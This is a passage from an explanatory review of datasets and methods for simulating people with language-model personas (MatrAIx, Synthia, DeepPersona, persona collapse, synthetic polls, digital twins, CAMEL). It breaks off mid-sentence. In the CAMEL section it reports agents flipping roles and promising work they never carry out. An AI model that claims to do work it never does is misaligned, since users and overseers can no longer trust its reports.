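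*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, August 2026) applies the same principle to far more attributes. It is a system for testing products on simulated users, which it draws from a dataset called Persona 8B. Each persona has up to 1,290 attributes, from age and region to risk tolerance, interest in knitting and the habit of writing comments in code. Every attribute has a fixed list of possible values.

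No one could fill in a joint distribution of that size. Even 30 attributes with five values each have about 10²¹ combinations. Li and colleagues instead use a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links that never loops back on itself. A link means that one attribute depends on another, as education depends on age. The program draws the attributes with no incoming links first, then each remaining attribute given the values it depends on, which the graph calls its parents:

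*P*(whole persona) = product over all attributes of *P*(attribute | its parents)

Li and colleagues linked two attributes when a published source breaks one down by the other. They also used a language model to suggest pairs they might have missed, and a person accepted or rejected each one. The graph has 6,999 links. It also includes 18 hidden factors, such as financial security, which make groups of attributes vary together but do not appear in the finished records.

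To draw an attribute, the program scores each possible value with three terms:

score = prior × adjustment × mask

The prior is the value's share of the whole population. The adjustment raises or lowers the prior according to the parents. The mask is 0 for forbidden combinations and 1 for all others. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the English proficiency of a persona from North America whose primary language is English. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

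| Proficiency | Prior | Share among people whose primary language is English | Share in North America | Score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 10% | 0 (forbidden) | 0% |
| Basic | 30% | 8% | 20% | 0.053 | 2.8% |
| Fluent | 25% | 30% | 35% | 0.420 | 22.4% |
| Native | 15% | 60% | 35% | 1.400 | 74.7% |

The score for "Native" is 0.15 × (0.60/0.15) × (0.35/0.15) = 1.4. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, 1.873, gives the final probabilities. "Basic" becomes rare but stays possible, while the mask removes "None". Keeping the reweighting separate from the mask allows unusual people to remain in the dataset.

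The method works less well when two parents carry overlapping information. For example, most North Americans speak English, so multiplying both ratios counts some of the same evidence twice. Li and colleagues can reduce each ratio's effect with an exponent, but they have to choose its value.

The program generated about 10 billion records, nearly all of them synthetic. A filter with 21 rules for contradictions then rejected 239,310 of them. The 1,290 attributes form 831,405 possible pairs, so a record can pass all 21 rules and still contain an odd combination. The program also removed about 253 million synthetic records that matched another record on 14 key attributes, then cut the total to a chosen size. The paper's title gives that size as 8.3 billion, but its detailed count is 8,399,989,719.

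### Extracting personas from real people

A graph can reproduce only the relationships its builders put into it. A real person's records already contain such relationships, including ones that no statistical office has measured.

*SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, to write first-person life stories, each based on one user's posts on Bluesky, a social network with open data. The researchers kept English-language accounts with 100 to 1,000 posts over two years, because shorter histories led the model to invent details and longer ones did not fit in its prompt. This left about 170 million posts by 650,000 users, of whom they sampled roughly 3,000. They removed names, links and contact details, and left out replies and reposts.

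To use the stories as synthetic respondents, Rahimzadeh and colleagues first estimated each narrator's demographics. A model read each story and answered questions about the narrator's age, income and so on many times, which gave a probability for each answer. A program then matched each participant in a real survey with the most similar persona, and a model answered the survey's opinion questions as that persona.

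Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared Synthia with Anthology, an earlier method in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model invents life stories without any source. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution of answers has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other, so zero is a perfect match. On one survey, Synthia and Anthology tied at 0.35. On the other, Synthia scored 0.38 and Anthology 0.43, with variation of about 0.06 between setups. The human reference values were 0.06 and 0.08, so both methods remained far from matching real opinion.

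Synthia's stories, which were written from posts, were much more coherent than Anthology's. A model judge found at least one contradiction in 63% of the Anthology stories, 18% of the Synthia stories and 4% of the human-written personas from PersonaChat. (The paper's text gives the first two figures as 0.63% and 0.18%, but these must be fractions, because Anthology averaged almost one contradiction per story.) In one contradictory Synthia story, the narrator was born into a wealthy family but wanted to help immigrant parents with their living expenses. The judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time.

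Even when a model writes a story from real posts, it can add claims that the posts don't support. Rahimzadeh and colleagues split the stories into single claims and checked each one against the posts. The posts supported 58% of claims in stories written from fewer than 20 posts and 75% in stories written from more than 200. The figure for 100 to 200 posts was almost as high.

Persona 8B's human-grounded records leave an attribute blank when the source doesn't support a value. For free text, such as a biography, a language model goes through the attributes in 53 batches and either chooses a permitted value or abstains. For surveys with coded answers, a program copies them into the record. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, supplies only 18 variables, so records based on it are mostly blank. Six people rated 100 of the extracted personas and gave them an average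 of 4.1 out of 5. The lowest-rated criterion was avoiding unsupported claims, which averaged 3.8.

The public release contains 999,847 personas:

| Source | Personas |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 |
| Stack Overflow's survey of programmers | 113,120 |
| Amazon reviewers | 97,915 |
| General Social Survey | 63,532 |
| PRISM, a study of people's preferences about AI | 1,487 |
| MatrAIx volunteers | 355 |
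| Synthetic, from the graph | 400,000 |

More than half of the 599,847 human-grounded personas thus describe people notable enough for a Wikipedia biography. To compensate, Li and colleagues chose the synthetic personas so that the whole set came as close as possible to world figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence. They matched each distribution separately, so the release can have about the right number of older people and of rural people but the wrong number of older rural people.

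### How much detail to generate

A persona in Persona Hub is usually one or two sentences long. In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model judge count distinct attributes and found an average of 4 per persona in Persona Hub and 51 in their own dataset. Their generator had used about 200 per persona, but many were too subtle for the judge to recover from the text.

To decide which attributes a person might have, Wang and colleagues collected 62,224 questions and answers, mostly from chatbot conversations, in which knowing more about the user would improve the answer. A model extracted the relevant attributes and arranged them in a tree with 8,496 entries, such as lifestyle → food preference → vegan.

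For each persona, a program draws age, gender, occupation and location from tables, because a model would favor majority groups if it chose them itself. The model then writes the person's values, outlook and one to three life events, and derives hobbies from them. The program picks the remaining attributes from the tree. Half are close in meaning to the core of the profile, 30% are further away and 20% are remote, which adds some surprises. The model fills in each attribute with the profile so far as context.

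When GPT models gave personal advice based on these profiles, a judge rated how well the advice suited the persona. Scores were highest with 200 to 250 attributes per profile and fell at 300. The best number may be different for an agent that has to play the persona rather than advise it.

Wang and colleagues also simulated answers to the World Values Survey in six countries. The paper reports that DeepPersona did better than its competitors on every measure, but its table shows it ahead in only 19 of 24 comparisons. For the United States, the earth mover's distance from the real answers was 0.73 with DeepPersona, 0.78 with OpenCharacter, an earlier persona dataset, and 1.17 when the model was prompted only with the country. Most of the gain came from having individual personas at all, and less came from their additional depth. A second test, on personality questionnaires, is harder to trust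 because DeepPersona's results for Argentina and India are identical on all four measures.

### What the MatrAIx trials found

A large dataset is useful only if the agents act on its personas. MatrAIx uses personas in surveys, in chatbot conversations, on websites and in apps. It includes 1,010 tasks, and Li and colleagues ran eight of them in 18,189 trials. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took turns playing the personas, usually about 1,000 per task.

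The choice of model often mattered more than the persona. On a page of subscription plans for the software Notion, the personas chose a paid plan in 23% of trials when Opus played them, 76% with GPT and 94% with Haiku. Across 88 kinds of answer, two models playing the same persona typically agreed no more often than by chance. Li and colleagues checked whether the age group that agents reported matched the persona's. It did in all 1,000 trials with Haiku, but in only 16% with GPT and 17% with Opus, about the rate of random guessing.

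Personas had a clearer effect when an attribute was directly relevant to the task. In a test of whether users would keep using a financial chatbot, all three models ranked the four levels of trust in the same order.

Li and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether agents express the attributes in their personas. They chose ten style attributes, including humor, politeness, wordiness, emoji use and code comments. For each attribute in each of the four settings, they tested five personas with one extreme and five with the opposite, for a total of 400 trials. A model judged whether the agent's actions showed the assigned style. The agent passed 366 trials (91.5%) with Opus 4.8 and 317 with GPT-5.6.

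The failures were systematic. In the app setting, Opus stayed polite in all five trials that called for rudeness. GPT-5.6 failed all 20 trials that called for a long-winded speaker. A supplier who wants to train staff on rude or rambling customers would run into these limits.

Passing this test means that the agent followed a description of its style, not that it resembles a person. An agent that put emoji in every sentence would pass as an emoji user even if no real user writes that way, because the test didn't compare the agent's behavior with people's. No person checked the verdicts, and Opus 4.8 judged both its own performance and GPT-5.6's. Li and colleagues say that none of their experiments establish whether the personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do. They recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test on real users.

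### Cost, privacy and licensing

| Dataset | Main cost | Link to real people | License or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Hub | A model call for each text and each round of relationships | Types of people inferred from web text | Report describes itself as for research only |
| Nemotron-Personas-USA | Building the statistical model, then two model calls per record | None beyond aggregate statistics | CC BY 4.0 |
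| Synthia | A model reads at least 100 posts per persona | One Bluesky user per persona | Research only |
| Persona 8B, human-grounded | Up to 53 batches of extraction per text | One real person per persona | CC BY 4.0 for the volunteers' answers |

Drawing a record from Persona 8B's graph requires no language model, so generating billions was affordable. Having a model play the personas is what costs money. Li and colleagues used only 20 to 24 personas per model for the app tasks because those trials cost much more. Synthia keeps costs down by using a model that can run on consumer hardware. DeepPersona is more expensive because the model writes a couple of hundred attributes with the growing profile in its prompt.

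Privacy is simplest for Nemotron-Personas because none of its records started from an individual. Synthia replaces account names with random codes, blurs the times of posts and promises to delete data if concerns arise. But it also releases the network of who follows whom, and because follow lists on Bluesky are public, someone could try to match that network to real accounts. Synthia relied on Bluesky's terms of service, whereas the 355 MatrAIx volunteers each consented and could decline any question. Persona 8B also removes names from its Wikipedia records, but a detailed profile of a famous person may still be easy to recognize.

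CC BY 4.0 allows commercial use as long as the user gives credit. NVIDIA distributes the extended US edition under its own license, so a company should check which edition it has downloaded.

The most practical way to create the supplier's five hundred callers is probably to sample five hundred records from Nemotron-Personas-USA, then have a model add details the calls depend on, such as each caller's order, budget and history with the company. NVIDIA's tutorial adds new fields this way, with one more request to the model per person. The supplier would still have to check that the agents don't all respond to a late delivery the same way, a failure known as persona collapse.

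## Checking personas against real people

The supplier's five hundred callers may resemble its customers in one respect and not in another, and the respect that matters depends on how the agents are used. For a forecast of cancellations, only the share of agents who cancel a late order has to match the share of customers who do. For staff training, the agents should differ from one another as much as customers do, from the very patient to the furious. A rehearsal for a call with one important client requires an agent that makes the choices that client would make.

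### A test for each kind of match

In this example with invented numbers, five customers rate from 1 to 5 how willing they are to wait for a late delivery. Three panels of agents answer the same question, and each agent imitates one customer.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eve | Average | Standard deviation | Alignment score | Correlation with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
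| Customers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.41 | | |
| Panel A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.70 | None |
| Panel B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Panel C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The test for the average compares means or percentages. Panels A and B pass, but Panel C's average patience is 0.8 points too high.

For the spread, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which is another name for the earth mover's distance in the Synthia study. With two groups of equal size, a program sorts both sets of answers, pairs them off in order and averages the gaps. For Panel A the gaps are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1.2. Dividing by 4, the largest possible gap on this scale, gives a distance *W* of 0.3. The alignment score is then:

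alignment = 1 − *W*

Panel A scores 0.70 even though its average matches the customers' exactly. Panel B scores 1.00 because it contains the same five answers as the customers, even though it assigns them to the wrong people.

To test how well agents match individuals, a researcher correlates the agents' answers with those of the people they copy. Panel C does best, at 0.97. Panel A has no correlation because its answers never vary. The average error per person can be misleading on its own. It is 1.2 points for Panel A and 2.4 for Panel B, so an agent that always picks the middle option can look fairly accurate. Any score for individuals should be reported with the score from giving everyone the same average answer.

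People change their answers when asked again, and two samples of the same population never agree exactly, so no agent can be expected to match human data perfectly. Some respondents in cheap online surveys may also be bots. In a May 2026 Q&A, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, describes a hypothetical person who would earn $30,000 a month by running five AI accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey. Pew's own panel allows one account per person, and its members average fewer than two surveys a month.

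### What happens when a model writes the details

The personas in most large datasets contain a lot of text that a model invented. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what this text does to simulated opinion. They built four tiers of persona:

- "Meta" personas have an age, sex, race and state drawn from joint census figures. No model is involved.
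- "Objective tabular" personas add facts such as income, education and occupation, which a model picks from fixed categories.
- "Subjective tabular" personas add political affiliation, leisure preferences and the like, in the model's own words.
- "Descriptive" personas are free-form portraits that a model writes from the census details.

Li, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 meta personas for each US state and used six open-weight models to expand them into about a million personas in all. The researchers then gave each agent its persona and a multiple-choice question to answer.

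The clearest results come from simulated presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the meta personas came closest to the real 2024 vote. Each increase in model-written detail moved the result further left, until every state voted Democratic. The same shift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results the models had presumably seen in training. Telling the models to stay neutral made no substantial difference, nor did having one model play personas written by another.

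For a vote between two candidates, the Wasserstein distance is the gap between the real and simulated percentages for either candidate. If 52% of a state's voters chose the Republican and 40% of the agents do, *W* is 0.12 and the alignment score is 0.88. A 12-point miss would be a serious error in an election poll, even though the score looks high.

Model-written detail also affected answers outside politics. Li, Chen and colleagues wrote 20 further questions on subjects such as cars, college majors and films. As the personas gained model-written detail, the agents increasingly preferred a more expensive green car to a cheaper ordinary one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. These questions had no human answers for comparison, but 500 questions from Pew surveys, on 15 topics, did. The bias grew with model-written detail there too, though much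 more on some topics than others.

One possible reason is that the personas became more positive and more subjective the more the model wrote, as measured by a program that rates the sentiment of text. Descriptive personas for Florida were full of words like "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and lacked terms for hardship. Personas who are all cheerful and well connected will tend to answer social questions alike.

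The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of detail from the effect of its accuracy. From the subjective tier onward, the model could set a persona's party, and if it wrote "Democrat" too often, the simulated vote would lean left however short the profile was. A builder can catch such errors before running any agents by comparing the mix of parties, incomes and illnesses in the dataset with official figures. The direction of the lean also depends on the model. The chat model Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right.

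### Persona collapse

Agents can also give similar answers when their personas are very different. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this collapse. They combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, political leaning and hobbies, into 2,000 personas, discarded the incomplete or contradictory ones, and had eight models play the remaining 1,144. Each agent took a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced itself three times.

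An agent's 44 answers on the personality test can be treated as a point in 44-dimensional space. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues use three methods to compare the agents' points with those of 2,058 Americans who took the same test.

Coverage measures how much of the human range the agents reach. A program draws a sphere around each person's point, large enough to include a set number of their nearest human neighbors. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one agent.

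Uniformity measures whether the agents form clumps. The program picks random locations in the region that the agents occupy and finds the distance from each location to the nearest agent. It also finds the distance from a sample of agents to their own nearest neighbors. The result is the Hopkins statistic:

*H* = (sum of distances from random locations) / (sum of distances from random locations + sum of distances from agents)

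If the agents are scattered irregularly, the two sums are about equal and *H* is near 0.5. If the agents form tight clumps, a random location is usually far from any agent while each agent is close to another, so *H* approaches 1.

Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in around each point. Points along a wire have a complexity of 1, even if the wire winds through the whole space. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues don't rely on coverage alone because such a wire could pass through most of the human spheres, scoring 0.89 for coverage in their illustration.

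The table below gives the human reference and six of the eight models. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level in the persona (low, neutral or high) and the agent's score on that trait. The gap is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores of "high" and "low" personas divided by the typical spread within each group.

| | Coverage | Uniformity (*H*) | Complexity | Fidelity | Gap (*d*) |
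|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model comes close to the human figures on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, which was further trained on literary characters, gave the middle answer to 84% of the personality questions. MiniMax-M2-Her looks excellent on uniformity and scores higher than people do on complexity, but its coverage shows that almost all of its agents lie outside the human range.

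The models that follow their personas most faithfully also exaggerate them. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of more than 6. A model can easily keep the "high" extraverts above the "low" ones by pushing both groups to the ends of the scale, where few real people are. A set of agents can therefore do very well on a test of whether each one follows its persona and still be a poor match for a real population.

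Xiao, Zhang and colleagues compare these gaps with ordinary differences between groups of people, where a gap of 2 is huge. That benchmark is too strict, because those groups weren't chosen for the trait being measured. If scores follow a bell curve, the top third of people and the bottom third differ by about 4.1 on the same measure. Qwen3-4B's gap is close to that. Qwen3-32B's is more than three times as large, so the exaggeration is real, but less extreme than the original comparison implies.

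Coverage and complexity grew slowly as the number of agents rose from 50 to 1,100, and both stayed far below the human level. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that even datasets as large as Persona Hub can't close this gap, though they didn't test anything near that size. Extra training on role-play made coverage worse in both model families where they could compare models before and after the training.

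The collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most clustered model on personality, was the most varied on moral questions. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern and gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the 131 moral scenarios. In the self-introductions, agents stated their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. A builder who needs agents to play rich and poor customers should check that they actually talk differently.

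This study used mostly small, open-weight models and no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Such models did play the personas in the MatrAIx trials, and the choice of model often mattered more than the persona. This suggests that general-purpose models have a related problem.

### Whether more detail helps

Several researchers still recommend longer profiles. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that more detailed and realistic personas steadily improve a simulation. They took five personas that a model had written and made a shortened version of each. Then they had DeepSeek's chat model take a 120-question personality test 300 times with each version.

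With the full profiles, the results varied less from one repeat to the next for all five personas. The personas were also easier to tell apart. Bai and colleagues used a program to cluster the test results without persona labels, then scored how well the clusters matched the personas, from about 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). For all five personas together, the score rose from 0.73 with the short profiles to 0.98 with the full ones. Most of the gain came from one pair that was nearly indistinguishable with the short profiles. That pair's score rose from 0.08 to 0.92, while the other pairs already scored above 0.95 with the short profiles.

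This is compatible with the work on persona collapse because the two studies measure different things. Bai and colleagues test whether one persona gives steady answers and whether a handful of personas can be told apart, while Xiao, Zhang and colleagues test whether a thousand personas cover the same range as real people. If a thousand agents fell into ten equal clumps, two agents drawn at random would come from different clumps about nine times in ten. They would usually pass the test for being distinguishable even though the population as a whole was badly collapsed.

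Bai and colleagues do test at the population level, comparing how average personality scores change with age in agents and in people. They report that the agents' curves came closer to the human ones as the personas became more realistic. But a curve of averages would look the same if every forty-year-old agent gave identical answers, so this test can't rule out collapse either.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested how added detail affects many personas at once. They started with only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. At each level of detail, they recorded the model's internal activations while it answered questions as each persona, and measured the average distance between personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance fell from 14.38 for the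 simplest personas to 5.90 for the richest, though a figure caption gives the latter as 5.41. For personas from NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset, the distance was 5.25.

The same study also tested how well agents predict people's responses, which is more direct evidence about behavior than distances inside a model. On marketing tasks in several industries, agents given only an age and a gender were 61.8% accurate. Accuracy was 52.7% for agents given "ideal customer profiles" written by a model and 50.7% for those given profiles written by experts. But an ideal customer profile describes the buyer a company hopes to attract, so this result may not apply to details about an actual person.

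The findings on detail seem to conflict less when we consider where the detail came from. Li, Chen and colleagues added details that a model had made up, and results got worse. More text made Bai and colleagues' agents steadier, but a steady agent can still be wrong. Neither result is a reason to leave out facts that a builder has collected about a person, and the best results for individuals come from agents with a great many such facts.

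### Persona Generators

One proposed remedy is to search for variety directly. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) observe that a model asked for varied people rarely produces unusual combinations of traits, so they improve the program that writes the personas rather than writing better personas by hand. A language model edits the program's code, the new version generates a population for a given setting, and a score measures how widely that population's opinions and preferences are spread. The best versions go on to the next round, and the process repeats for hundreds of rounds. The finished program can take a short description of a new setting and produce a varied set of personas for it.

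Paglieri and colleagues aim to cover what is possible, not to reproduce how common each kind of person is. Such a population would help the supplier find the rare caller who breaks the refund procedure, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how many customers will cancel, because it deliberately overrepresents unusual people. The supplier would also need to check that its unusual callers resemble some real ones, since a population can be rich and still lie outside the human range, as MiniMax-M2-Her showed.

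### Synthetic respondents in opinion surveys

*Out of One, Many* by Argyle and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea of polling a language model. Their method, which they called "silicon sampling", turned the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into short first-person descriptions with details such as race, age, party and ideology. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how each person had voted. The correlation between the model's answers and the real votes was at least 0.90 in each of three presidential elections.

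Votes were relatively easy to reproduce because the descriptions included party and ideology, which on their own predict how most Americans vote. Later tests covered a wider range of questions, with much less encouraging results.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, September 2026) compared synthetic surveys with high-quality polls of real people. The synthetic surveys used digital twins, agents each built from profile information to stand for a respondent. They estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

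Those two errors can easily occur together. If every agent answers like a typical member of its age group, with all the young agents saying yes and all the old ones saying no, the groups differ far more than real ones do, and agents of the same age never disagree. Earlier in the year, the Pew Research Center had described the same pattern in other studies, along with a tendency to understate how much people disagree. Pew uses synthetic answers only for experiments, not in its reporting.

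Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has published several tests. It has an obvious commercial interest, but its results agree with Pew's. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put questions from other pollsters and market researchers to 2,000 US adults and to a matched set of agents. On common political questions, the error was within 4 points overall but averaged about 10 for subgroups. The online version, Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, includes a question on which 100% of the agents chose "somewhat important", compared with 43% of the people.

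Simulated respondents seem to match real people best on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a system called Theseus came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Polls on presidential approval are widely published, so a model may get the figure right without simulating anyone. A fair test therefore needs questions whose answers haven't been published.

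Morris and colleagues also raised the number of agents from 500 to 5,000. This barely changed the error, as expected, because a larger sample reduces only random error. The margin of error on a percentage is at most about 4.4 points with 500 independent respondents and 1.4 with 5,000. If the agents share a bias of 10 points, that bias remains however many agents are sampled.

Elections held after a model is trained test it on results that can't have been in its training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data and averages of real polls with the results of 14 Senate races in November 2026. The synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, and the polling averages missed it by 6.4 (both are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses). The difference is smaller than on obscure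 survey questions, perhaps because party loyalty makes most votes predictable.

Synthetic respondents sound most useful for small groups, which are expensive to survey. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health to crime. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. For example, if 60% of all customers would wait for a delivery, a company would do better to assume 60% for every age group than to ask a model about each one.

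Ratto also found that the errors were largest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others, and different models distorted the same group in different ways, so researchers could not apply a single correction to the results afterward.

Adding more information about each respondent may not solve this. The survey platform Prolific, which sells access to real participants, surveyed and interviewed 996 Americans. It then simulated them with no information, with demographics, and with demographics plus interview transcripts. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the researchers concluded that simulated surveys are suitable for exploring a question and seeing which way opinion leans, but not for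 measuring opinion.

### What the Colgate-Palmolive figure measures

In a more favorable result from market research, Colgate-Palmolive and the consulting firm PyMC Labs reported in October 2025 that synthetic consumers reached about 90% of human reliability. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not mean the agents predict purchases with 90% accuracy.

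One study used 57 earlier surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a new personal-care product. Models asked to pick a number from 1 to 5 tend to choose numbers near the middle, so the researchers asked for a short written answer instead. A program converted the text into an embedding, compared it with a sample statement for each of the five ratings, and turned the similarities into a probability for each rating. This restored much of the spread that is lost when models give ratings directly.

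The 90% figure concerns the ranking of products. For each survey, the researchers averaged the purchase ratings, then correlated the synthetic averages with the human ones across all 57 products. They divided the result by the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents, which is roughly the best any method could achieve. As a hypothetical example, if the two human halves correlated at 0.80 and the agents correlated with people at 0.72, the score would be 0.72/0.80, or 90%.

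This may be very useful to a company choosing the best three of ten toothpaste ideas. But the figure doesn't measure whether any one agent matches any one shopper. It is also based on what people said they would buy, which often differs from what they actually buy.

The spread of ratings and the ranking of products need separate tests, because checking only the spread can miss a poor ranking. When the study's researchers removed demographic details from the prompts, the overall distribution of ratings still looked human, but the agents became much worse at telling which products people preferred.

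### Digital twins of individuals

The best-known attempt to copy individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by Park and colleagues (2024). An AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. Each transcript went into an agent's prompt, and the agent then answered questions from the General Social Survey as the person interviewed.

The agents gave the same answer as the person they simulated about 69% of the time. When Park and colleagues had the participants retake the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the widely quoted figure of 85%. Agents that knew only a person's demographics scored 71% on the same relative measure, so the interview improved the score considerably, but agents could get most of the way there without it.

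Other twins have done worse. Gupta (2026), in the *Science News* article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on research showing that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they model. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 preregistered studies that compared people with twins built from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The 164 outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person. The distortions it identified included stereotyping and too little difference between individuals.

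A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04). Park and colleagues' 85% is a measure of accuracy, which can be high even when correlation is low. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, an agent that says yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, but its answers have no correlation with theirs. The questions also differed between the two studies. A two-hour conversation about someone's life covers many of the topics in the General Social Survey, whereas a twin asked to react to a hiring algorithm must extrapolate from answers on other subjects.

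Few companies can interview each customer for two hours. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) note in *Synthetic Personalities* that most published twins are built from either a few demographic facts or data collected for the purpose, while firms usually have customer records, loyalty programs and repeated surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore built detailed twins from an existing panel survey.

The supplier could use its existing records to test a twin of the plumber, a long-standing customer. It would give the agent the first eight years of his orders and complaints, hold back the ninth, and ask what he did each time a delivery was late in the ninth year. The obvious baseline is to predict that he does whatever he did most often before. If twins of a few dozen customers don't predict better than that baseline, the extra biographical detail isn't improving the predictions.

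## Letting agents talk to each other in role

A synthetic respondent only answers a question, but two agents talking to each other can produce a whole conversation without the builder recruiting anyone. Each agent's reply becomes part of the text that the other continues, so one agent's mistake can mislead the other, and no person is there to correct either. CAMEL, an early and influential system of this kind, appeared in 2023.

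### The trading bot

To complete a long task, chatbots in 2023 needed a person who could keep writing good prompts. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) replaced that person with a second agent. In its main example, someone wants a stock-trading bot but may not know how to build one. They supply only the idea and two roles: a stock trader, who gives instructions, and a Python programmer, who carries them out.

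Before the conversation starts, another agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a concrete task. Here it proposed a bot that monitors social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades accordingly. The agents need a task this specific, and a person who knows nothing about trading would struggle to write one.

A program then puts the task into two system messages, one for each agent. The trader first tells the programmer to install the Python libraries needed for sentiment analysis and stock trading. The programmer lists three libraries with the commands to install them, and asks for the next request. The trader tells the programmer to import the libraries, and they continue until the trader decides the task is done.

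In symbols, *U* is the user agent (the trader), *A* is the assistant agent (the programmer), *I* is an instruction and *S* is a solution. After round *t*, the record of the conversation is:

*M*ₜ = {(*I*₀, *S*₀), …, (*I*ₜ, *S*ₜ)}

The next round has three steps:

1. The user agent reads the record and writes an instruction: *I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ).
2. The assistant agent reads the record and the new instruction, then writes a solution: *S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁).
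3. The program adds the new pair to the record: *M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {(*I*ₜ₊₁, *S*ₜ₊₁)}.

Only the conversation record changes from one round to the next. Both agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, so only their system messages made one a trader and the other a programmer. Li and colleagues call this method "inception prompting" because people write prompts only at the start, and the agents then prompt each other.

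### What each line of the prompts is for

The two system messages are nearly symmetrical. Each addresses its agent in the partner's voice, so the "I" in the programmer's message is the trader. Most lines are there to prevent a particular failure.

| Line in the system message | Agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| States both roles and says never to forget them | Both | Tells the agent who it is and who its partner is |
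| "Never flip roles!" (the assistant's adds "Never instruct me!") | Both | Stops the assistant from taking charge |
| Decline an instruction honestly, with reasons, if you can't carry it out | Assistant | Prevents harmful, illegal or false answers |
| Begin with "Solution:" and be specific | Assistant | Keeps the format fixed and prevents vague promises |
| End with "Next request." | Assistant | Keeps the conversation moving |
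| Write each instruction in a fixed format, with any input it needs | User | Produces pairs that can go straight into fine-tuning |
| Reply with only an end-of-task marker when the task is done | User | Prevents an endless exchange of goodbyes |

Li and colleagues still found four kinds of failure in the conversations. The first was role flipping, in which the assistant started giving instructions and the user agent followed them. Questions from the assistant can contribute to this, presumably because the user agent then has to answer. Second, the assistant sometimes repeated the instruction instead of carrying it out. Third, it sometimes promised to do something ("I will...") and never did it. Fourth, some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye over and over, sometimes continuing even after their messages had acknowledged the loop.

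The agents may have flipped roles because both ran on the same assistant model, but only one had an assistant's job.

The program ended a conversation when any of these things happened:

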